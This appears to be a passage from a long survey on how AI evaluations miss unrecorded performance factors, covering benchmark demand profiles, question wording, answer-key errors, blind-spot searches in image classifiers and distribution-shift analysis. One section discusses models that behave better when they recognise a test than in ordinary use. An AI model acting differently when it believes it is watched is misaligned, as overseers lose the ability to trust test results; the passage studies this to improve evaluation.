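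Comparing abilities with demands can explain scores that seem to contradict each other. In the version of their paper published in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on OlymMATH Easy, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard. Depending on which score they saw, a reader might conclude that the model reasons well or that it can't reason. Its ability was 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. A typical GSM8K question demands levels 2 and 1 respectively, whereas OlymMATH Hard reaches 4 or 5 on some scales. GPQA requires less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy but more knowledge of science.

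A score also depends on the mix of questions. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the questions whose highest demand was knowledge of natural science. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeating the hardest of these questions 500 times would push the score below 40%, although the model would be no worse. This would be a covariate shift, and because the demand level is a recorded feature, an evaluator could forecast the new score from the old results.

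Many benchmarks don't cover what they are supposed to measure. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as covering a scale only if its ratings on that scale averaged at least 2 and had a standard deviation of at least 1. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, was designed to measure quantitative reasoning and knowledge of natural and formal sciences, but it met this requirement only for attention, the ability to pick out details from the information provided. A hospital that chose a model by its MedCalcBench score would therefore learn little about how well the model performs on harder calculations.

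*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to jobs, and warns that some tasks demand a "hidden" capability that the system does not reliably have. This would be a blind spot if the evaluators had not included that capability as a feature.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Zhou and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well the forests predict success. AUROC is the probability that the forest gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. Random predictions score 0.5 and perfect ones score 1.

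The team compared the forests with two predictors that use the question's text but no ratings. One is a random forest given a numerical summary of the words. The other is a small Llama model, trained further to predict success from the full text. The table gives averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
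| Forest with the 19 ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Forest with a summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Llama model reading the question | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

For the last two columns, the team withheld whole tasks or whole benchmarks from training. The ratings predicted less accurately on new benchmarks but held up better than the alternatives. The forest that used a summary of the words did slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which topics were associated with success in the old benchmarks, and those associations did not hold in the new ones.

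Microsoft, one of the institutions behind the study, says in its account *ADeLe* that predictions on new tasks are about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the study's main results is an AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o, but that is on familiar tasks. Its AUROC is 0.85 on new tasks and 0.83 on new benchmarks. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

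The predicted probabilities were well calibrated: the model correctly answered about 70% of the questions given a 70% chance of success. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on new benchmarks. Predictions can be well calibrated even when a feature is missing, as with the detector, whose average across dry and wet nights was correct.

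Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on new benchmarks mainly to a lack of varied data. Their 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands untested and contain too few questions that the best models get wrong. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The newest models are much stronger than o1, so a factor model trained on these questions would have even fewer of their failures to learn from.

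Omitted features could produce the same decline. Each benchmark has its own question style, answer format and grading, which none of the 19 columns record. A forest trained on some of a benchmark's questions may identify the others by their typical combination of ratings, and so account for these differences indirectly. It can't do this for a benchmark absent from its training data. The experiment doesn't show how much of the decline comes from omitted features and how much from a lack of varied data.

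### Whether other features can fill the gap

Naming every feature may be unnecessary. If the test questions are varied enough and the predictor is capable enough, it may pick up the effect of unnamed features from the named ones. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence for this in the supplement to their *Nature* paper, where they retrained the forests with some of the columns withheld.

| Columns available | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
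|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| The six most important | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

Atypicality, volume and unguessability predict success fairly well by themselves, yet withholding all three barely makes the predictions worse. The other columns must contain much of the same information. On new benchmarks, six columns do almost as well as 19, and for o1 they do better (0.74 instead of 0.71), possibly because a forest with fewer columns has fewer accidental patterns to learn.

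The Llama model also supports the argument up to a point. It received no ratings, but on familiar tasks it predicted success as well as the forest that had all 19 ratings, so it found useful features in the text without being told what they were. On new benchmarks it did worse than the forest, as one would expect if some of those features were proxies that did not correlate with success in the same way there.

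A single forest trained on all 15 models' answers to the same questions had 15 times as much data but was no more accurate than the separate forests. Zhou and colleagues expect a wider range of questions to help more, but the experiment did not test this. It also did not test a more capable predictor than the Llama model, which had only 8 billion parameters, and far stronger models now exist. The researchers also caution against choosing a few features based on one set of models, because the most important features for the DeepSeek models differed considerably from those for the others.

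### Wording and format

Even perfect ratings would leave out how a question is worded. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that two very similar phrasings would typically receive the same ratings even if a model answers one correctly and the other incorrectly. They class this as aleatoric uncertainty, although an evaluator could record which phrasing was used. The effect of phrasing looks like chance in a factor model that uses only the ratings.

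The order of questions can have a similar effect. In *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026), a vision-language model scores photographs of streets by answering 12 questions about each. Sending the identical request again changed the scores by an average of 0.011 points, about 1% of the typical difference between two places in the same city. Reordering the 12 questions for the same photograph changed the scores by 0.53 points, or 45% of that difference. Using a second photograph of the same unchanged place changed them by 0.80 points.

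Sending the same request repeatedly would not have revealed this problem, because the scores would have shown almost no unexplained variation and an evaluator might have concluded that they were reliable. A city that changed the order of the questions between two surveys could mistake the effect of the new order for a change in its streets. The test of question order used only 40 images and measured ratings, which have no correct answer, so order may affect the accuracy of answers more or less than it affected the ratings.

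Efforts to test models with fewer questions could hide such effects. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand scales to select a small set of questions that represents a larger one. Zhou and colleagues likewise removed about 62% of their questions as largely redundant, and found that the remaining 6,179 gave similar ability estimates for all 15 models. But questions with the same ratings are redundant only if no other feature of them affects performance. Two phrasings of one question look like duplicates on the scales, so this procedure would tend to discard the comparison that could reveal an effect of wording.

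### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) bases a benchmark on such comparisons. Its 544 prompts are easy for people. One requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

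Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five answered between 96% and 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variations in a family, their average fell to 85.8% (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Each of the five could still give at least one correct answer in every family.

Much of this decline follows from how the errors are distributed. Suppose a model answers each prompt once and gets 3% wrong, or about 16 of the 544. If the errors filled whole families, they would affect only four, and the model would be fully correct on 97% of families. If each error fell in a different family, they would affect 16, and the model would be fully correct on 88%. The reported average is close to 88%, so the errors seem to be scattered over many families.

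This pattern is hard to predict with a factor model based on demands. The four prompts in a family are meant to be about equally hard, so they would probably receive nearly the same ratings and the same predicted chance of success. Whatever makes a model fail on one of them and succeed on another is missing from the columns. The cause could be the wording, the layout, or the randomness with which many models choose words, and the combined figure of 85.8% doesn't separate these. To separate them, an evaluator would have to compare repeated answers to one prompt with answers to its variations.

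Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with images than with text and symbols. The demand scales cover only text, so they don't measure how hard something is to see.

Human difficulty would be a poor substitute for that column. In *StateSight* (2026), 30 adults solved 60 image-based spatial puzzles, and some puzzles that were easy for people were difficult for models. The models' most common error was perceiving or reconstructing the image wrongly, ahead of reasoning incorrectly about it.

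### Errors in the answer key

A failure recorded in the data may also result from a flaw in the benchmark. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested 12 language models on 3,076 medical questions. All 12 answered the same 47.1% of the questions correctly, and all 12 missed the same 107 questions (3.5%). On 94 of those 107, at least eight models chose the same "wrong" answer. The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer key, and it judged the key to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107.

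A factor model fitted to such data would treat the faulty questions as difficult. It might then learn that language models struggle with the kind of medicine those questions cover, when the models may have answered correctly. The audit is not conclusive, because Claude Opus 5.5 may share misconceptions with the other 12 models. Removing the 65 questions and another 60 doubtful ones left the ranking of the 12 models unchanged. Faulty keys may therefore matter little for comparing models, but they can still mislead anyone predicting which questions a model will fail.

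### Whether the model takes the situation to be a test

Evaluators can vary a test's wording and correct its answer key, but they have more difficulty varying whether the model classifies the situation as a test. Test scenarios may contain cues such as an invented company or an unusually tidy problem. If a model's behaviour depends on such cues, the relevant performance factor is how the model classifies the situation, correctly or not. This factor will usually differ between testing and use, because the cues come from the testing.

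When developers release a new model, they commonly publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Some recent system cards report how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it seemed to be in a test, and examine whether it behaved differently in those cases. A model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, so the absence of a remark doesn't show that it treated the scenario as real.

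A hypothetical example shows how this limits extrapolation. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in 99% of the cases it takes to be tests and in 90% of all others. If it recognises 80% of the test scenarios as tests, it will behave acceptably in 97.2% of them. If it takes only 5% of cases in ordinary use to be tests, it will behave acceptably in 90.5% of those cases. It will then behave unacceptably more than three times as often in ordinary use as in the tests, even if the tasks are the same.

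If the model recognised every test, evaluators would measure 99% and have no data on how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Reweighting the test cases couldn't correct this, just as it couldn't make up for the snow missing from the detector's test. A broader test suite wouldn't necessarily help either. It may capture many unnamed features of the tasks, but if the model recognises the added tests too, they won't provide the missing data.

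The effect probably matters more for conduct than for ability. A model probably solves an equation the same way in a test, but it might follow a rule more carefully. The demand scales concern what a model can do, and Zhou and colleagues recognise that safety-critical uses may also need scales for propensities, or what a model tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities alongside capabilities. But if evaluators measure a propensity only in situations that the model treats as tests, the estimate will have the same limitation.

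Evaluators can reduce the difference between tests and ordinary work by building tests from records of that work, which contain fewer artificial cues. They would still need evidence that the model behaves the same way on these tests as in ordinary work.

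## Experiments with planted failures and searches for unlabelled ones

In most of the studies so far, nobody knew every condition that affected the system, so nobody could be certain which were missing. Experimenters can avoid this problem by hiding a feature from a system, or training it to fail on certain cases, and then testing whether a search can find the failures without using that information.

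### A simulator without ambulances

*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Developers often train such agents in a simulator, where mistakes do little harm. Suppose a driving simulator contains no ambulances. The trained agent has no feature for them, so it represents a road with an ambulance and the same road without one as the same state. It should pull over for the ambulance and otherwise drive on, but it has to choose one action for both situations, however long it trains in the simulator.

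Ramakrishnan and colleagues call a simulator state s a blind spot if

A(r, π(s)) = 1 for at least one real situation r that the agent perceives as s

Here π(s) is the action the agent has learned for state s, and A is 1 if that action is unacceptable in the real situation and 0 otherwise. A state counts as a blind spot no matter how rarely the action is unacceptable, even if an ambulance is present in only one of 10,000 matching situations.

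An observer who sees the real situation can report whether the agent's action was acceptable. One report of an unacceptable action proves that the state is a blind spot, but favourable reports can't prove that it isn't, because the observer may not yet have met the situation in which the action is wrong. If an ambulance makes the action wrong and is present in 1% of the situations that the agent can't tell apart, 100 independent reports will all be favourable 37% of the time.

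The observer can also demonstrate the task while the agent compares each demonstrated action with its own choice. A difference between them is weaker evidence, since both actions may be acceptable.

### Learning when to ask for help

The method uses these reports to estimate the probability that each state is a blind spot. First, the Dawid-Skene algorithm alternates between guessing which states are blind spots and estimating how often each kind of report misleads, until the guesses stop changing. A random forest then learns to predict blind spots from the agent's own features, including in states nobody has reported on. Because blind spots are rare, a forest could be right most of the time by never predicting one, so the training repeats the known blind spots until they are as common as safe states. The team then adjusts the warning threshold so that the forest flags a realistic share of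 states.

The team tested the method in two simple games, with a program in place of the human observer. In Catcher, the agent moves a paddle to catch falling fruit. The version that represents the real world also contains bad fruit, which the agent should avoid but can't distinguish from good fruit. The table gives F1 scores (1 is perfect) for states without reports. A strict observer accepts only the best action, and a lenient one objects only to serious mistakes.

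| Feedback in Catcher | Strict observer | Lenient observer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on the agent's action in random states | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Correct actions shown in random states | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Demonstrations of whole games | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Demonstrations, plus verdicts where the agent would have acted differently | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Corrections while the agent plays | 0.46 | 0.52 |

Feedback in random states works best, but people can rarely provide it, because they would have to judge isolated moments from all over the game. Demonstrations contain little information about what to do near bad fruit, because a good player keeps away from it. Corrections come from the situations the agent gets itself into, which are the ones that matter when it acts alone.

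In the other game, a version of Flappy Bird, the agent must fly low near certain copper pipes but can't tell copper from steel. With a lenient observer, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 on average, and one that always asked scored 13. An agent that had learned its blind spots from corrections asked 14% of the time and scored −125. One that had learned them from demonstrations with verdicts asked only 5% of the time and scored −373, worse than never asking. The verdicts had marked the early part of the flight as safe, so the agent flew high without asking.

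### When no known feature correlates with the missing one

The forest can predict blind spots only if they correlate with features that the agent has. Ramakrishnan and colleagues state this assumption and give the example of an agent that has no feature for emergency vehicles but may still register a vehicle's size or colour. In their version of Catcher, the fruit's position served as a proxy for the missing feature, because the agent had a feature for position and bad fruit fell only in the right half of the screen. The agent still couldn't tell good fruit from bad, so it could only learn to be careful on the right.

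*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) describes a case without a usable proxy. An agent in a video game sometimes jumps over the coin it is supposed to collect. The researchers trained two programs, directly on the test levels, to decide when the agent should ask for help. One program received the game's image and asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when the coin was absent. The other received only the features that the agent had learned, and its requests did not depend on the coin's location. A warning system that relies on a model's own features can therefore have the same blind spot as the model.

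### Inferring the missing feature from behaviour

An observer with better information can sometimes work out what an agent is missing from its mistakes. Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, distinguish errors caused by a missing feature from slips. A colour-blind agent consistently treats red objects as green, whereas slips are random. For each possible set of missing features b and each slip rate η, the method calculates how probable the observed actions would be:

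P(b, η | actions) ∝ P(b) · P(η) · Π P(action | situation, b, η), multiplied over all observed actions

In a test on a simple grid, an agent had to collect green objects and avoid red ones but couldn't tell the colours apart. After 100 observed actions, the method assigned a 70% probability to the correct explanation, that the agent lacked only colour. It was much worse at estimating how often the agent slipped, with 40% as its most likely rate when the true rate was 10%. Including the slip rate still helped, because when the researchers fixed it at 1%, the method attributed slips to further missing features.

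In another test of the method, people had to prepare dishes from memory in a mock kitchen where nothing distinguished the salt from the sugar. About 24% of their actions were errors, and the salt and sugar accounted for less than a third of those. The method identified exactly these two blind spots in about 30% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. It also inferred that participants probably believed the salt was sugar.

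The observer must already know the correct actions and have a list of features that includes the missing one. Evaluators can therefore use the method to find features that a system lacks, but not features that are missing from their own records.

### How searches for unrecorded subgroups work

Evaluators can address that problem by having a program search for groups of similar cases on which the system makes many errors. By 2020, researchers in medical imaging were calling such unrecorded groups "hidden stratification". Several automatic search methods followed, most of which have three steps.

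The program first turns each image into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The vectors may come from the last layers of the system under test, which requires some access to its inner workings, or from an outside model such as CLIP. The program then clusters the images by their vectors and by the system's errors or confidence. Giving errors too little weight produces clusters of similar images with ordinary error rates, while giving them too much can group unrelated mistakes. The last step is to name what the images in a cluster share. Gannamaneni and colleagues note that a search called Spotlight leaves the naming to people, while one called Domino uses another neural network.

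Like the networks that predict errors from the image itself, such a search can detect a feature nobody recorded, as long as the feature affects the vectors.

### Planted blind spots in image classifiers

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested four methods of searching for blind spots on failures they had planted. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained 100 classifiers to detect whether a picture contained a square. They mislabelled training pictures with certain combinations of features, so that each classifier learned between one and three blind spots. The classifiers were right on about 99% of other pictures and on almost none of those in the blind spots.

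A group found by a search counted as part of a planted blind spot if at least 80% of its pictures came from that blind spot. The blind spot counted as found if such groups together covered at least 80% of it. Suppose a blind spot contains 100 pictures, and the search returns a group of 50 pictures, 45 of them from the blind spot. The group qualifies but covers only 45% of the blind spot. If another qualifying group covers 40 more of the blind spot's pictures, coverage rises to 85% and the blind spot counts as found. The discovery rate is the share of planted blind spots that a search finds. The false discovery rate is the share of the search's groups that don't belong to any planted blind spot.

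The team repeated the experiment with photographs from COCO, a large public collection. To train an animal classifier, for example, they used images in which they had mislabelled zebras, or elephants that appeared with people. Because photographs are harder to search, they lowered both thresholds to 50%.

| Search | Source of the vectors | Discovery rate, shapes | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
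| Barlow | A network trained to resist small changes to images | 43% | 9% |
| Spotlight | The classifier under test | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | CLIP | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier under test, reduced to two numbers per image | 88% | 48% |

Even the best search missed more than half of the planted blind spots in photographs. One of the searches, PlaneSpot, is the team's own method. The false discovery rate on the shapes was between 2% and 9% among classifiers where the search found at least one blind spot. The team couldn't calculate this rate for photographs, because a group outside the planted blind spots might still be a real weakness.

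All four searches did worse when a classifier had several blind spots, often because they merged two into one group. Most also had more trouble with blind spots defined by many features, which contain fewer images. Every search was less likely to find a blind spot that depended on whether the square was above or below the middle of the picture. This may be because image networks learn to recognise an object wherever it appears, so their vectors contain little information about its position. A pedestrian detector that fails near the edge of the image could be hard to diagnose for the same reason.

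These results probably overstate how well the searches would find natural failures. Almost every picture in a planted blind spot was misclassified, whereas the invented detector discussed earlier still found four out of five pedestrians on wet nights. The team also tuned each search on 20 other classifiers with known blind spots, which evaluators of a real system don't have.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

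In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) planted failures in a classifier trained to recognise an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They added bright vertical lines and a hospital tag to the training images, both more often when the patient had the condition, so the classifier could use these marks as a shortcut. In the test images, the marks were equally common with and without the condition.

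The team treated the lines as a recorded feature and the tag as an unrecorded one. Comparing images with and without lines revealed a gap in accuracy but missed the much larger gap that the tag caused. Without information about either mark, the search still found groups whose accuracy matched that of the four real subgroups (no mark, lines, tag, or both).

The search was a simplified version of Domino. It divides the images into 15 groups so as to maximise

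Σ log Σ P(group) · P(vector | group) · P(prediction | group)^γ

where the inner sum is over groups and the outer sum over images. A higher γ gives more weight to the classifier's predictions. The original Domino also uses the correct answers. Without them, the search can sort new images before anyone has diagnosed the patients, although measuring a group's accuracy still requires the diagnoses.

On X-rays without planted marks, the search consistently found groups with an accuracy below 60%, while most groups were around 90%. No group defined by metadata, such as age, sex or other illnesses, had an accuracy that low. In photographs of skin lesions, the search found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions with an accuracy of 5%. That is about 700 errors, of which at most 17 can be missed cancers, so nearly all were false alarms.

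*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the same X-ray collection, reports that accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% in the discovered groups and from 80% to 94% in the groups defined by metadata. After correction for the number of comparisons, 11 of the 15 discovered groups differed significantly in accuracy from the remaining images.

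Much of this wider range arises because the search used the classifier's predictions to form the groups. The group with 61% accuracy consists almost entirely of X-rays that the classifier called positive. Over the whole test set, the classifier found 47% of the enlarged hearts, correctly cleared 94% of the other patients, and was right on 87% of all images. These rates imply that about 58% of its positive answers and 91% of its negative answers were correct. Sorting the X-rays by the classifier's answer, without any search, would therefore produce almost the same range.

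The follow-up argues that differences in how common the condition was can't fully explain the gaps, because the share of enlarged hearts that were detected also varied, from 10% to 98%. But this share also depends on how the cases were grouped. A group made up of positive answers will contain few missed cases, whatever the images show.

The planted marks are better evidence that the search can reveal a missing feature, but one of the natural groups is also informative. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in a group on which the classifier was 76% accurate. They retrained the classifier to do better on that group, without using pacemaker labels. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the condition) then rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on pacemaker cases. Only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so a gain this size could be due to chance.

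### Groups without a name

Bissoto and colleagues named the groups by comparing how common each recorded attribute was inside and outside each group. Several groups remained wholly or partly unexplained. In two of them, many images showed tubes and other support devices, yet the classifier found 39% of the enlarged hearts in one group and 15% in the other. The names also depended on which model produced the vectors. Four groups were positively associated with lung diseases when the vectors came from a version of CLIP trained on biomedical data, but none were with ordinary CLIP.

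The team suggests that specialists examine such groups for a feature missing from the metadata. A hospital can also use a group without naming it, by sending new images that fall into it to a doctor. A car would have to run the search's clustering on board to recognise such a group, because an operational design domain can't specify a condition that has no name.

### Names that fit the images but not the failure

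A convincing name for a group of errors can still be wrong. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A search designed to return errors may collect only the other 10%, and anyone who looks at that group will conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw such false conclusions. They showed groups of photographs to 15 computer science students, who described where an object detector seemed to fail. The researchers then looked for up to 40 photographs matching each description and measured the detector's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if the detector's accuracy was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had enough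 matching photographs to test.

| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino was significantly better than showing people random errors. PlaneSpot had found more planted blind spots than Domino in the earlier tests, so recovering planted failures well doesn't guarantee that people will understand the output.

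How well a description fitted its group was almost unrelated to whether it was correct. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs shown were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of groups from the two searches. The three students who looked at each group all gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups, including one of broccoli on pizza.

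A description is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on all kinds of matching cases, including those the system handled correctly. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) offers a tool that tries to collect every example that fits a given description. If the evaluators in the zebra example had used such a collection, they would have found an accuracy of 90%.

### Patterns that arise by chance

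A search that compares many groups will find some with high error rates even if the errors are random. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, examine this problem for language models. They start with a list of yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether a question is long, and calculate how much the model's error rate differs between questions with and without each property. Then they create decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the questions. Because the decoys are meaningless, any large difference in their error rates is due to chance. At a given threshold,

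estimated share of false findings = (L / K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, D the number of decoys above the threshold, and R the number of real properties above it. Suppose that six of ten real properties pass, along with four of 200 decoys. Chance would then account for about 0.2 of the six, or 3%. Properties that pass must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on questions held back from the search.

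One test used 160 questions about linked tables. The team made some questions harder by requiring a longer chain of lookups. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave wrong answers to 65% of the questions with a long chain and 7.5% of the others. The procedure confirmed this pattern and five more, four of them closely related to it.

On samples from two public benchmarks, the procedure confirmed nothing. SliceLine, which searches for combinations of properties with high error rates, still returned groups with error rates of 55% to 57% on one benchmark and 85% to 93% on the other. An evaluator might well have reported these groups. In a separate analysis, questions with many names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 percentage points lower than the rest, but the difference shrank to 5 points on the held-back questions.

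The lack of confirmed patterns is weak evidence that none exist. In simulations with samples of the same size, the procedure confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time. The decoys had no advantage over a standard statistical correction for multiple comparisons. On simulated data without real patterns, modelled on one of the benchmarks, the decoys led to a false report 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the standard correction. The most useful part for an evaluator is probably the check on held-back cases, which also works for clusters of images.

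### Newer searches

Several recent methods try to make groups easier to name and the names more reliable. *HiBug2* (2025) reverses the usual order by first generating visual attributes for the images and then looking for combinations of attributes with many errors, so every group has a description from the start.

Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, criticise using an outside model to name groups, because its explanation may be unrelated to why the system failed. In one of their examples, Domino's naming method described a group of misclassified women with the word "man". Their method works on networks that predict named concepts, such as a bird's size and the background, and then derive the answer from those concepts alone. It clusters the errors by concept and reports the concepts that best explain each cluster.

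They tested CB-SLICE on bird photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land, which makes the exceptions hard to classify. For each group of exceptions, they took the best-matching cluster and checked its ten most typical images. When they trained the network one way, 78% of these images belonged to the right group with CB-SLICE and 72% with Domino. When they trained it another way, the figures were 83% and 62%. Spotlight reached 5% at most, although it had found 79% of the planted blind spots among the shapes. A method's performance on one set of known failures is evidently a poor guide to its performance on another.

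The comparison favours CB-SLICE in that the concepts supplied to the network included the background, the feature that defines the failing groups. The other three tests were similar. The four tests show that the method can pick the responsible feature from a list, but not that it can find one missing from the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete set of concepts may make the method less effective. The method also needs a specially built network, which rules it out for most purchased systems, although developers can add a layer of concepts to some existing networks.

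In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object that clusters of medical images without a clear meaning don't tell clinicians what failed. They instead predict missing metadata, such as age group or image quality, from each image, and correct the predicted probabilities using a small set of labelled images. Training methods that used these predictions often did better on the worst-performing group. One method's accuracy on that group rose from 66.9% to 79.0% for retinal photographs, but another's fell from 77.7% to 74.5% for chest X-rays. The resulting groups are easy to name, but they cover only attributes chosen in advance.

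Most of these tests use classifiers that give one answer per image. *GH-ESD* (2025) introduces a benchmark for object detection and segmentation (marking the exact outline of each object). A detector may miss only one of ten pedestrians in a street scene, so a search for its weaknesses has to compare individual objects and their surroundings.

### Conditions absent from the data

Like the worst-case bounds discussed earlier, these searches can't cover conditions missing from the data. If the test images contain no snow, a search will produce the same report whether the detector handles snow well or badly. Experiments with planted failures don't test for this limitation, because the experimenters always include examples of the failures in the data they search.

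*HiBug2* also tries to predict errors beyond the images available for the search. These predictions must use attributes that a person or a model has proposed, and evaluators can confirm them only by collecting or creating suitable images. If no one has proposed a condition and it appears in no image, evaluators need another source of information, such as experience with the system in a different place.

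## Comparisons of the same system across places, groups and periods

A system used in a new place may encounter conditions that its test didn't include, and its results there can reveal a performance factor that nobody had recorded. But a higher error rate doesn't identify that factor, because the new place may just have more of the conditions that were already difficult in the test, or the system may do worse under conditions that look the same in the records.

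### Dividing a drop in performance

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, estimate how much each of these contributes. Let R_P(x) be the error rate at recorded features x in the test data P, and R_Q(x) the error rate at the same features in the new data Q. An analyst can compare the two only at feature values that occur in both data sets. If the new place has snow and the test had none, there is no R_P for snow. The method therefore uses an artificial "shared" mix S, in which feature values are common only if they are common in both data sets:

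S(x) ∝ P(x) · Q(x) / [P(x) + Q(x)]

The increase in the error rate is then the sum of three parts:

1. average of R_P over S − average of R_P over P
2. average of (R_Q − R_P) over S
3. average of R_Q over Q − average of R_Q over S

The first part is large if the new place has more of the conditions that were difficult in the test, and the third is large if the system does badly in conditions that were rare or absent in the test. Both come from a changed mix of recorded features. The second part compares the two error rates over the same mix, so it measures conditional shift.

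When the detector moved to a wetter city, its miss rate rose from 3.8% to 11% at night and from 1.1% to 1.5% by day. If the share of night cases also rises from 30% to 60%, the overall miss rate rises from 1.9% to 7.2%. The formula gives a shared mix with 44% night cases. The overall miss rate for this mix would be 0.44 × 3.8% + 0.56 × 1.1% = 2.3% at the test's miss rates and 5.7% at the city's. The three parts of the increase are therefore 0.4 percentage points (from 1.9% to 2.3%), 3.4 points (from 2.3% to 5.7%) and 1.5 points (from 5.7% to 7.2%).

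If the evaluators had also recorded whether the road was wet, the same calculation would divide the increase differently.

| Part of the increase, in points | Only day or night recorded | Wetness recorded too |
|---|---|---|
| More of the test's difficult conditions | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Different miss rate at the same recorded values | 3.4 | 0 |
| Conditions that were rare or absent in the test | 1.5 | 4.3 |
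| Total | 5.3 | 5.3 |

As before, recording wetness turns the conditional shift into a change in the mix of recorded features.

The conditional part is a remainder containing everything that changed the miss rate without changing the recorded features. This includes shifts in omitted features, real changes in how the system or the world works, and changes in how people measure or label the outcome. A scratched lens that raised the miss rate to 11% at night and 1.5% by day would produce the same 3.4 points as the rain, so the calculation wouldn't show which was the cause.

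The size of the remainder also depends on the mix used for the comparison. Reweighting the test data to the new city's mix, rather than to a shared mix, would leave a remainder of 4.5 points. Cai and colleagues found that different definitions of the shared mix led to similar conclusions, but the exact percentages deserve little confidence.

When there are too many features to tabulate every combination, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to predict, from the features alone, which data set a case came from. They give test cases more weight the more likely they are to have come from the new place, and new cases more weight the more likely they are to have come from the test data. The weighted average error in each data set then estimates what its average error would be over the shared mix. The method needs correct answers for some cases from the new place, though fewer than training a new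 system would. It compares only two data sets at a time and works only for performance measures that are averages over cases.

### A missing column for education

To test the method, Cai and colleagues trained a program on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person has a job, then used it in Maryland. They deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The program's inputs are the recorded features, so any feature missing from the records is also missing from the program, and adding it changes both.

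The program was right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to conditional shift, with a standard error of about one point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in the mix of people. When the team added education as a feature and retrained the program on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. In another test, the team trained a program only on people aged 25 or under and used it on the general population. The method correctly attributed 17.2 points to people who were rare or absent in the training data and almost none to conditional shift.

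In an experiment with satellite images, two networks learned to recognise land use from images taken before 2013 and then classified images from 2016 onwards. The second was also trained to make its internal features look alike in old and new images, which should have protected it against a changed mix of those features. Both lost about seven points of accuracy, but mostly for different reasons. Almost all of the first network's loss came from a changed mix of internal features, while 5.3 points of the second's came from conditional shift. The additional training made the two periods harder to tell apart by their features, but it didn't make the network more accurate on the later images.

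### How often conditional shift dominates

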